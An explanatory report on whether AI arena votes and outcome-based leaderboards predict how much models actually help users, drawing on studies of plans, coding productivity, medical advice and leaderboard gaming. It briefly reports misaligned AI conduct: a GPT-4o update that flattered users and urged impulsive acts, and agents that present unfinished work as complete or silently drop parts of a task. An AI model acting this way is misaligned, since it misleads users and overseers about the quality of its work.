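*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to an arena. On a website called Planorama, 126 people answered math and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by AI models. For each of 300 questions, they saw two plans and chose the one they expected to help more. The website then gave them one of the two at random, regardless of their choice, along with a calculator or web search. They had three minutes to answer.

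The experiment produced 5,584 votes and 4,388 attempts to use the plans. Balepur and colleagues combined accuracy and speed into one measure of how much each plan helped, adjusting for users' skill. The plan that most voters preferred was also more helpful for 52% of the math questions and 56% of the trivia questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The true figure may be somewhat higher, because each plan had only about seven users and luck must sometimes have made the worse plan look better. If voters pick the truly better plan with probability v, and the experiment identifies that plan correctly with probability h, they will agree with probability

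v × h + (1 - v) × (1 - h)

Agreement averaged about 54% over all questions. If h were 0.7, v would be about 0.6. With 300 questions, the 95% interval around 54% runs from about 48% to 59%, so voters may have had only a modest ability to pick the better plan, or none.

Another test in the study avoids this problem. The website assigned plans at random, so the researchers could compare people who got the plan they had chosen with people who got the other one. The two groups' accuracy and speed were mostly similar. This also makes it unlikely that people were choosing plans that suited them personally but not the average user.

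Voters tended to prefer shorter plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated the question's words. For a question about the film-maker Andrew Stanton's notable works, they preferred a plan that told users to find the "biggest box office hit" over one that said to find the "major films". Five people who used the preferred plan searched for that phrase and landed on the wrong page. Users of the preferred plan answered correctly 67% of the time, while everyone who used the other plan answered correctly. Voters would have had trouble foreseeing this without trying the search.

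Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by people and AI agents using unhelpful plans. In most of them, the plan's steps were correct but the user or agent carried them out badly, so checking the plans for errors wouldn't have prevented most of these failures.

The experiment doesn't rank models, because both plans in a pair came from the same model. They may also differ less than answers from two models would, which would make it harder to choose between them. The plans could not reveal the answer, which a chatbot would usually give.

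### Satisfaction after the work

People might judge an assistant more accurately after working with it. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2026), 112 people answered nine questions about a 406-page flight manual, with a bonus for correct answers. Each person had the manual and a chatbot that could search it. The chatbot used one of three Llama models, with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

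People using the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models were about equally accurate, and both groups were significantly more accurate than people using the smallest model. On a combined score for usability and satisfaction, the smallest model got 7.0, the middle one 4.4 and the largest 7.7. The only statistically reliable difference in these scores was between the middle and largest models, even though their users were about equally accurate. The scores also didn't reliably reflect the lower accuracy of people using the smallest model.

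The participants never learned which of their answers were right. One question asked how long it takes to turn a plane around in the air. The chatbot often gave the time for a full circle, which is twice as long as turning to face the other way, and many people reported that figure even when the reply said 360 degrees. People who didn't notice the mistake had no reason to rate the chatbot lower for it.

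Training can also change satisfaction without changing results much. *CollabBench* (2026) compared three versions of one small model by having 15 people work with them on a shared task. The two versions with extra training both helped people finish in fewer steps than the original. These two were about equally efficient, but one had also been rewarded for its emotional tone, and people rated it much higher for trust and empathy. They described the other trained version as efficient but cold. With only 15 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference in efficiency between the two.

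However, *Kolab* (2026), a study of professionals working with AI on long projects, reports that their ratings of the collaboration correlated with the quality of the finished work. Long projects may give people more chances to discover mistakes before they rate the AI.

### What developers believed and what the clock showed

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, tested how well experienced programmers judge whether AI is helping them (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI could be used on each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

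Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

These developers had done the work themselves, so they had much more information than an Arena voter who has just read two answers. But they were estimating time, which people may misjudge even when they can tell good code from bad. The trial also compared work with and without AI, so it didn't test a ranking of models. People who overestimate every model's benefit by 39 percentage points will still rank the models correctly.

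The measured slowdown applies to tools from early 2025. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, who completed more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% among the 10 developers from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by an estimated 4% among the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

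The follow-up therefore doesn't show whether developers have become better at judging AI's benefit. METR (2026) separately surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR knew of only one study, the 2025 trial, that had compared beliefs with measurements for the same people on the same measure.

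### Good models, poor results

A model can do well by itself and still not help its users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues measured both how well models did alone and how well people did with their help. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of a patient with symptoms. The participants had to name the medical conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had decided the correct answers beforehand.

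The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or health website. They also gave the same descriptions directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one in conversation with a user | Chose the right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
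| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using any of the three models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They chose the right action about as often as people without an assigned model, but named relevant conditions significantly less often.

In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important symptoms. The models suggested several possible conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were correct. Of the conditions that users put in their final answers, 39% were correct, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking out the model's correct suggestions. An Arena voter has a similar task when two models give different answers to a medical question.

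Afterward, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the comparison group to recommend AI models to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had done no better at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions. Users of the other two models were no more willing than the comparison group. The question was about AI models in general, so the answers aren't ratings of GPT-4o, but they suggest that a model can impress people without improving their decisions. The researchers collected the data in 2024, and newer models may ask better questions or give clearer advice.

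*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) compared far more models. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with one of 13 models or without AI, and experienced professionals graded the work on a seven-point scale. On analysis and writing tasks, models working alone scored about half a point higher for every tenfold increase in the computing used to train them, and the best averaged above 6. People using the models averaged about 4.35, however strong the model was. They improved the weaker models' work but made the strongest models' work worse.

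Noise alone is unlikely to explain why users did not improve. The 95% interval for the change in their grades per tenfold increase in computing runs from about -0.33 to 0.27 points, which excludes the half-point gain that the models achieved alone. If users get the same average grade with every model, no rating can predict those grades, however accurately it measures the models.

Better models may still save time. Merali reports that tasks took 8% less time for each year of model progress. But the calculation treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so it mixes the benefit of a newer model with the benefit of having any model. Among AI users only, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with about 6% less time, which could be chance (p = 0.31). Merali's earlier experiment with translators, also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), found clearer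 gains, with a tenfold increase associated with 12.3% less time and grades 0.25 points higher. Whether users benefit from a better model may therefore depend on the task.

Merali also asked participants how helpful the AI was, but participants did not vote between models, and the paper reports only the average rating over all models, 3.58 out of 5.

### The experiment that would test the question

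None of these experiments ranks many models both by votes and by users' results on the same tasks. Computer Agent Arena comes closest, with 12 agents, but the same person cast the vote and judged whether the work was correct. Studies with three or four models give almost no information about a correlation. The table shows how uncertain the estimate would be if a study found a correlation of 0.7 between votes and results.

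| Models in the study | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 4 | -0.80 to 0.99 |
| 7 | -0.11 to 0.95 |
| 13 | 0.24 to 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.45 to 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 |

A direct test could combine Planorama's procedure with a range of models even wider than Merali's:

1. A participant with a task to do sees answers from two anonymous models and votes.
2. The researchers randomly assign the participant one of the two models to finish the task with, regardless of the vote.
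3. Graders who don't know which model it was score the finished work.
4. The participant rates the model, once before seeing the grade and once after.
5. The researchers fit Bradley-Terry ratings to the votes on half of the tasks and test how well they predict the grades on the other half.

Random assignment matters because people who choose their own model may differ in skill. If experienced analysts chose model A, its users would get better grades even if it helped them no more than model B would. The two ratings in step 4 would show how much opinions change once people learn how they did. Giving the same tasks to the models alone would show whether votes predict the quality of a model's own work better than they predict its users' results.

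Each model would also need many users. Merali's analysis of computing power used 316 graded submissions, or about 25 per model, which leaves a model's average grade uncertain by about 0.7 points either way. If the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a true correlation of 0.7 would appear as only about 0.45 with 25 submissions per model. Raising that to about 0.66 would take roughly 310 submissions per model, or 9,300 for 30 models. At Merali's rates of $15 per task plus a possible $15 bonus, participants' pay would total between $140,000 and $280,000, not counting the graders.

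All 30 models should have been released within a few months of each other, so that general progress in AI doesn't inflate the correlation. The results of such models would probably differ less, though, so the experiment would need even more participants.

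## What happens when developers compete for the rating

Developers watch arena ratings and can change their models to score higher, but most of the evidence so far doesn't account for this. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure tends to become less useful once people start aiming for it.

An invented example shows how this could happen on an arena leaderboard. Suppose voters reward correctness and polish equally, and the two qualities are unrelated across models. If models differ twice as much in correctness as in polish, the correlation between ratings and correctness is 0.89. Some developers then tune their models for polish, until models differ twice as much in polish as in correctness. The correlation drops to 0.45, although voters' tastes haven't changed and no model has become less correct. If every developer had added the same amount of polish, the correlation would have stayed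 at 0.89. It drops because some developers tune for votes more than others, so unequal opportunities to tune can make ratings a worse guide to correctness.

### Llama 4 Maverick

On April 5, 2025, Meta released an open model called Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an Arena rating of 1,417, which put Maverick in second place. But that rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model people could download. A week later, the downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

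Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with many emoji. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Arena said Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference."

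Style control lowered the experimental version only from second place to fifth, still far above the released model, so length and formatting explain only part of its success. The rest could have come from a friendlier tone, better content or both.

The released model also did better on tests than 32nd place suggests. On an index of seven standard tests, Maverick scored 49, one point below GPT-4o and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it did badly at understanding very long stories, with 28.1% accuracy at 120,000 tokens compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results don't show whether tuning for voters made the experimental version better or worse at tasks, because only the released version was tested. The two versions ranked 30 places apart even though they presumably shared most of their knowledge.

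### Testing many versions and releasing the best

Meta had tested many more versions than that. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private Meta models on Arena in the run-up to Llama 4, plus another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for images. Google had 10 private models on the main site between January and March 2025, and academic labs had none. The researchers identified the anonymous models by asking each one which company had made it. Models sometimes get this wrong, so the counts are approximate. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's own models appeared in few battles.

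Singh and colleagues call this private testing an undisclosed privilege of a few companies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many models as the site had room for. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Some of Cohere's nine models were part of the study. According to Singh and colleagues, Cohere had never tested a private model before then.

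Arena also said it publishes a score only for the model the developer releases. Willison objected that this doesn't address the paper's point. If a developer releases whichever version scored highest, the published score is still the highest of many scores.

This makes the score too high even if all the versions are equally good, because luck puts some ratings above the true value and others below it. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, which takes about 1,200 votes. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best rating will be about 15 points too high on average. On Arena's text board in November 2026, 15 points was nearly half the distance between first place and fifteenth.

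| Equally good versions tested | Average error in the best rating |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

New votes on the released model don't have this error because the developer didn't use them to choose the model. If Arena counted only the new votes, the average error would disappear. If it combined them with the 1,200 old ones, 2,000 new votes would reduce the error from 15 points to about 6, and 20,000 would reduce it to less than 1.

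Fresh votes don't remove real differences in how much voters like each version. Suppose the ten versions also differ in true appeal, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The top scorer's rating will then be about 22 points above the average version's true strength. Fresh votes would remove the half of that lead that comes from luck, leaving about 11 points of real appeal. Versions of the same model may have nearly the same knowledge, so most of the difference in appeal could be style. If style accounts for 90% of the variance in appeal, about 10 of the 11 points come from style and 1 from correctness.

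The two sides disagree about how large the total effect is. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported gains of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected that these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to what luck alone would produce, because a rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. For a gain of 50 points from 20 versions, the versions' ratings would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, so the versions would have to differ a lot in true appeal or have very few votes.

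The researchers also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, one of Cohere's models, to the live site without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. As LMArena pointed out, the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a developer who can keep the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B were 38 points apart, with nine models between them. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so voters probably preferred one version.

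### Who gets the data

Developers also learn from the battles. A developer that runs a model on its own servers sees every prompt that Arena's users send to that model. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data from its battles.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, received 29.7% combined. This was partly because Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others. A Google or OpenAI model could appear in up to 34% of battles in a day, while no model from the smaller company Reka exceeded 3.3%.

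LMArena disputed the researchers' figure of 8.8% for open models' share and gave its own as 40.9%. The two sides mostly disagree about what counts as open. The researchers' figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%. LMArena also said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience.

In July 2025, Arena improved the weighting that keeps frequently shown models from counting too much in the ratings. Reweighting can correct the ratings for unequal exposure, but it doesn't give other developers the prompts they missed.

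Those prompts are useful because users repeat some of them. Cohere's models received 7.3% of their December 2024 prompts again, word for word, in January 2025. A developer with one month's prompts can therefore prepare for some of the next month's battles, even though Arena has no fixed list of questions.

To estimate how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena battles. They had GPT-4o compare each copy's answers to the 500 difficult user prompts in ArenaHard with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model of similar size. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

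| Training data from Arena | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Raising the win rate against that opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% is equivalent to gaining about 204 rating points. The MMLU score fell slightly over the same range.

LMArena objects that no humans voted in this experiment, so it doesn't show that the model would have gained as much on Arena. ArenaHard's rankings match Arena's very closely, but they might match less well for models trained on prompts like those in the test.

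The MMLU results also don't show that the improvement was only in style. This kind of training may add little factual knowledge, but it could improve a model's handling of difficult requests. Testing the model on Arena-like prompts with checkable answers would show whether more than its style had improved. The experiment does show that a model can improve greatly on Arena-like prompts without improving on a standard knowledge test.

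### Models that stop competing

Arena also decides when a model stops appearing in battles. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of the proprietary models and 88% of the open-weight ones.

Removing a model can distort the ratings if users' prompts later change. Russian prompts, for example, grew from 1% of Arena's total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In the researchers' simulation, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on another. If D is removed before the second kind becomes common, B's rating includes its early wins over D but not the later losses it would probably have had. Removing D halfway through changed the final order of the four simulated models. Because the researchers invented the win rates, the simulation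 shows that removals can change a ranking but doesn't measure how much they changed Arena's.

### What Arena changed

In its reply, LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly and to label some new scores as provisional. In September 2025, it began labeling a model's score "preliminary" if the model had been tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the released model has enough fresh votes. LMArena had also started limiting how many votes the most frequently repeated prompts could contribute, which removes about 10% of all votes.

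By April 2026, the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) stated that every developer may test several versions and that Arena keeps a public list of retired models. A developer that wants a score before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. Under that rule, Meta could not have kept the experimental Maverick's rating.

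Singh and colleagues' most urgent recommendation was to publish the score of every version tested. They also wanted a strict public limit on private testing, such as three versions at a time. The 2026 policy includes neither measure. Developers still receive their private results, can withdraw an unreleased model during testing, and get conversation data to help them improve it.

These rules deal with lucky scores and swapped models, but they still allow tuning for votes. In its first response to the study, which The Decoder quotes, Arena called helping models optimize for millions of people's preferences "a positive thing." That is reasonable for a birthday poem but much less convincing for a tax question, because voters may prefer an answer that is wrong.

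### When user approval misled OpenAI

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, though it didn't involve a public leaderboard. On April 24, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training, in which OpenAI scores the model's answers using several reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

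User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI first tried it on a small number of users. In such trials, it looks at thumbs-up ratings, how much people use the model, and their choices between side-by-side answers, which are much like arena votes. The users seemed to like the new version, and the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good too. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

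A larger trial would not have helped if its users had also liked the flattery. OpenAI recognized the problem within two days of the full release, partly from user feedback, so people could notice the flattery even though the trial ratings had not revealed it. The company now tests for flattery before release and says it will block a launch if the model behaves badly, even when user trials look good.

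### How few votes can decide first place

People can also vote dishonestly to raise or lower a particular model's rating, and researchers have warned that this could easily distort arena ratings. Arena tries to prevent this by discarding votes on prompts that ask models to identify themselves and votes from users whose voting is statistically abnormal.

Even when everyone votes honestly, a few votes can decide which model ranks first. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) searched 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models for those that most influenced the ranking. Reversing three of these votes put a different model in first place, and so did removing five. Random changes hardly affected the overall order.

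A few votes will always decide the order of two nearly tied models, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. The researchers also counted how many changes it took to lift the lower of two neighboring models so far above the other that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. On average across their datasets, that took about 13 times as many changes as swapping the two. A buyer who treats nearly tied models as equal is therefore much less likely to be misled by a few odd votes than one who looks only at first place.

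### Are ratings based on outcomes safer?

Ratings built from results can be just as fragile near the top. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that reversing 15 of 109,892 basketball results was enough to change the top-ranked NBA team. Game results are harder to manipulate than votes, though, because reversing one would mean changing who won on the court, while a dishonest voter only has to choose the other answer.

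Mojon and colleagues consider their law firm ranking hard to game, but a firm can improve its record by turning away cases it might lose. Testing every AI model on the same tasks prevents this kind of selection, as long as developers can't choose which results to publish.

Testing many versions and releasing the best also inflates scores on outcome-based tests. Suppose ten equally good versions each attempt 500 tasks, with a 50% chance of success on each. The best score will be about 3.4 percentage points too high on average. Retesting the chosen version on new tasks would remove that error, just as fresh votes do.

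Once a fixed test's questions are public, a developer can train a model on them. Arenas largely avoid this problem because, as on Arena, users keep writing new prompts, although many also repeat old ones. If a test uses private tasks that change regularly, training for it should mostly make a model better at that kind of work, provided the test scores good work above bad.

Defining a good outcome is also difficult. Agent Arena, Arena's leaderboard for longer jobs, includes a score for how well a model responds to correction. Until September 30, 2026, Arena calculated this score only from how a model behaved after a user corrected it. Suppose one model makes 20 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 18 when corrected, while another makes 2 and fixes 1. If the score were the share of mistakes fixed, the first model would get 90% and the second 50%, although the second made a tenth as many mistakes.

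A law firm chooses which cases go into its record, and under Arena's old method, the turns counted in a model's score depended on the model's own mistakes. Arena now scores every turn that it can judge. In October, it corrected a similar flaw in its score for command-line use, which had counted only sessions where something went wrong. Arena did not report that any developer had exploited the old scores, but a developer trying to raise them would have had no reason to prevent mistakes.

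## Leaderboards built from task outcomes

The two scores that Arena corrected in autumn 2026 come from Agent Arena, its attempt to rank models without pairwise votes. Each user works with one model on a longer job, and Arena ranks the models by what happens during the work. Other organizations rank models on paid freelance projects, office tasks or games. These rankings are closer to the law firm study than chat arena rankings are, but they still require a person's judgment or a rule to define success.

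### How Agent Arena works

A user describes a job, such as building a website or analyzing files. Arena randomly picks a model to be the orchestrator, which plans the work and decides when to search the web, write files or run commands. The user works with that model, sometimes for hundreds of turns, and doesn't learn its name even after giving feedback.

The tasks are realistic because users bring their own. Arena (2026) counted 160,480 tasks in one week before the June 2026 launch. About 26% involved writing or debugging code, and 11% were research. In their first message, 45% of users asked for a finished product, another 14% told the model to work on its own, and 28% only wanted advice.

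Arena scored the sessions on five signals:

| Signal at launch | What counted in the model's favor |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on the task was "approve", not "disapprove" |
| Praise vs. complaint | The user's messages contained more explicit praise than complaints |
| Steerability | The user corrected the model and accepted its fix |
| Bash recovery | After a mistake in Bash, a program that runs typed commands, the model needed few further tries to get a working command |
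| Tool hallucination | The model never called a tool that doesn't exist |

For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse sessions go with a given model than with one drawn at random. Write T_i for the model in session i and Y_i for the session's outcome. Let p_i(t) be the probability that Arena would give model t to session i, and q(t) the probability in a reference lottery, which is usually the same for every model. Each session gets the weight

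w_i = q(T_i) / p_i(T_i)

and the estimated effect of model t is

(sum of w_i × Y_i over sessions with model t) / (sum of w_i over sessions with model t) - (sum of w_i × Y_i over all sessions) / (sum of w_i over all sessions)

A model's effect is its own weighted average minus the weighted average for all models. Suppose Arena assigns half of its sessions to model A and a quarter each to models B and C. Users approve 60% of A's work, 50% of B's and 40% of C's. The plain average over all sessions is 52.5%, because half of them went to A. Weighting A's sessions by 2/3 and the others by 4/3 gives the three models equal influence and an average of 50%. A's effect is then +10 percentage points, B's is 0 and C's is -10.

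The weights matter more when the probabilities change over time, as they do whenever a new model joins. Arena also gives recent sessions extra weight. It then averages the effects across the signals and calls the result "net improvement". In the launch table Arena published with the method, net improvement ranged from +10.7% for GPT-5.5 (High) to -25.1% for Grok 4.3.

Random assignment prevents the selection of easy cases that can distort the law firm ratings, because it should spread difficult jobs and demanding users evenly across the models. Users also don't choose a model for its reputation.

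The scores are still relative. If a fourth model with 70% approval joins the example, the average rises to 55% and A's effect falls from +10 to +5, although A works as well as before. A buyer also can't tell from a positive effect how often a model succeeds. In August 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 (High) first with +12.19%, which could mean about 42% against an average of 30%, or about 92% against 80%.

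### What a user's approval can and can't tell us

"Confirmed success" means the user clicked "approve". This is better evidence than a vote between two chat answers, because the user has the finished file and may have tried it. But a user can still approve work that contains a hidden error, and so could the people who graded agents' work in Computer Agent Arena.

Arena's analysis suggests that such errors may be common enough to matter. When a user's first message asked for several things, the agents covered every part 58% of the time. They left a part incomplete 34% of the time and dropped a part without saying so in the remaining 8%. Arena calls presenting unfinished work as complete "bluffing". A user who doesn't check every part could easily approve such work.

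In October 2026, Arena launched a separate Alignment Index that counts three kinds of misconduct, including claims that a task is complete when it isn't. This misconduct doesn't directly lower a model's score on the main agent leaderboard, so a false claim that fools the user could raise its success score there while lowering its place on the Alignment Index.

Users who don't click at all can also distort the success rates. Suppose two models each complete 70 of 100 jobs. The first model's users click after 30% of jobs, whether the model succeeds or fails. The second model's users click after 30% of successes but only 10% of failures. If Arena counts only jobs with a click, the first model gets a success rate of 70% and the second gets 87.5% (21 of 24). Counting every missing click as a failure would favor whichever model's users click most. Although random assignment makes the sessions comparable,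 users of one model may still be more likely to report the outcome than users of another.

The other user signals have weaknesses too. Praise can reward flattery for the same reasons votes can. Steerability rewards a model for making a change the user accepts, even if the model was right the first time. This may be a concern because agents seldom resist corrections. They sounded firm or assertive after 26% of corrections, but declined to make the change after only 2.7% and argued that the user was wrong after only 1.4%. Most corrections are presumably justified, so these figures don't show how often an agent gave up a correct answer.

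The random assignment also has a small flaw. Arena (2026) says it may switch a session to another model when a response is likely to fail and break the session. If Arena still credited the first model with such a session, that model's score would benefit from its replacement's work.

### Scores that looked only at mistakes

The old steerability score favored models that made many mistakes and fixed most of them. Random assignment couldn't prevent this flaw, because it gives models similar sessions but doesn't control how many mistakes each model then makes.

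The old Bash score had the same flaw. Suppose two models each run 1,000 commands in 100 sessions. Model A makes a mistake in 10 sessions, all on hard commands, and needs four more tries each time to get a working command. Model B makes a careless mistake in 60 sessions and fixes it on the next try. B would get the better recovery score, 1 try against 4, even though it had 60 failed commands and A had only 40.

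The new score, which Arena renamed Bash Reliability on October 12, 2026, counts failures per command, so A does better, at 4% against 6%. Arena also changed how it detects failures. The old rules flagged some correct tests and empty searches as errors and missed errors within chains of commands. They also counted any working command after a failure as a recovery, even if it was unrelated to the original problem. An AI judge now assesses what each command was for and what caused any error. According to Arena, many models' scores changed as a result.

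The new score will probably be revised too. A model that makes 5 mistakes in 50 commands has a failure rate of 10%. If it also listed the contents of a folder 50 times, the rate would fall to 5% without any improvement in its work. A developer who trained a model on this score might get more harmless commands rather than fewer mistakes.

The new steerability score also penalizes repeated corrections more than single ones. Arena says the newest models need correcting less often, an advantage the old score did not reflect. Using the old score to compare them with older models would have understated their progress.

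### The Agent Arena Index

On November 18, 2026, Arena replaced the net improvement table with the Agent Arena Index, describing the change as a refresh to provide "clearer scores". The index drops tool hallucination and gives equal weight to four signals: Task Completion (the new name for confirmed success), praise vs. complaint, steerability and Bash Reliability.

Task Completion still comes from the user's last approval or disapproval, though its new name sounds more objective than the old one. Removing the tool hallucination signal also gave users' opinions more influence. Three of the five original signals depended on the user's reaction, and three of the remaining four do, so their share of the total rose from 60% to 75%.

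In the part of the index for software work, the ranking depends on which signals are counted. On November 22, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) led with 1,487 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) with 1,380 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) with 1,329. On Task Completion alone, Sonnet narrowly led with 1,346, followed by Fable with 1,338 and Opus with 1,334.

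If the index is a plain average of the four scores, Fable averaged about 1,537 on the other three signals and Opus about 1,395. Fable's large lead therefore came from users' praise, their reactions to its turns and its use of the command line. These matter because a job that needs no corrections takes less of the user's time. But a buyer who cares only whether users approve the finished work would have little reason to choose Fable, which cost a median of $33.11 per task compared with $8.38 for Sonnet.

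These scores don't come from battles, although they look like arena ratings, so a 107-point lead on the index doesn't mean a 65% chance of winning a vote.

### Do chat voters and working users favor the same models?

Arena published its text leaderboard and the Coding Index on the same day, so we can compare them. The table shows eight models that appeared on both.

| Model | Text leaderboard (votes) | Coding Index (sessions) |
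|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1st (1,527) | 7th (1,291) |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 2nd (1,520) | Below 15th |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 3rd (1,512) | 4th (1,327) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 5th (1,507) | 5th (1,315) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 8th (1,502) | 1st (1,487) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 9th (1,502) | 10th (1,263) |
| Beam 1.0 501B A23B | 117th | 58th |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 120B | 149th | 65th |

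When the first six models are ranked from 1 to 6 in each column, the squared rank differences add up to 44, so Spearman's rank correlation is 1 - 6 × 44 / (6 × 35), or -0.26. Using Task Completion instead of the whole index gives -0.09. With six models, the 95% interval around -0.26 runs from about -0.9 to 0.7, so the two lists could be strongly opposed or fairly similar.

Adding the last two models, which both lists place far below the leaders, raises the correlation to 0.48. This assumes that Argon is above 58th place on the Coding Index, which is very likely because it ranked 15th on Task Completion. A ninth model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, was also well behind on both lists, with 1,448 and 1,100 points, and would raise the correlation further. These increases are expected, because correlations are usually weaker among models with similar scores. Voters and working users apparently agree about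 which models are weak, but there is no sign here that votes can rank the leaders.

The comparison has serious limits. It includes only models that stood out enough for Arena to name them in both summaries. The text ratings also come mostly from everyday chat, while the Coding Index comes from software work, so the rankings might differ even if voters never made a mistake. Comparing the text ratings with Agent Arena's Chat Index, or the Coding Index with Arena's votes on web development, would help separate the effect of the task from the effect of the method.

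Still, Fable 5.2 scored 224 points higher than Fable 5.1 on the Coding Index, although voters rated them equally. Like Epoch AI's grades for office work, this gap suggests an improvement that the chat votes didn't show.

### Freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. An agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. The main result is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's.

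In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were at about 21%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). These scores measure how often a client could have used the AI's work instead of the freelancer's, which an arena rating can't measure.

The Remote Labor Index also has an Elo-style score, based on comparisons between different agents' work on the same project. This score can detect progress better than a success rate of 1% or 2% can when agents nearly always fail. But it can rise a long way without much benefit to clients.

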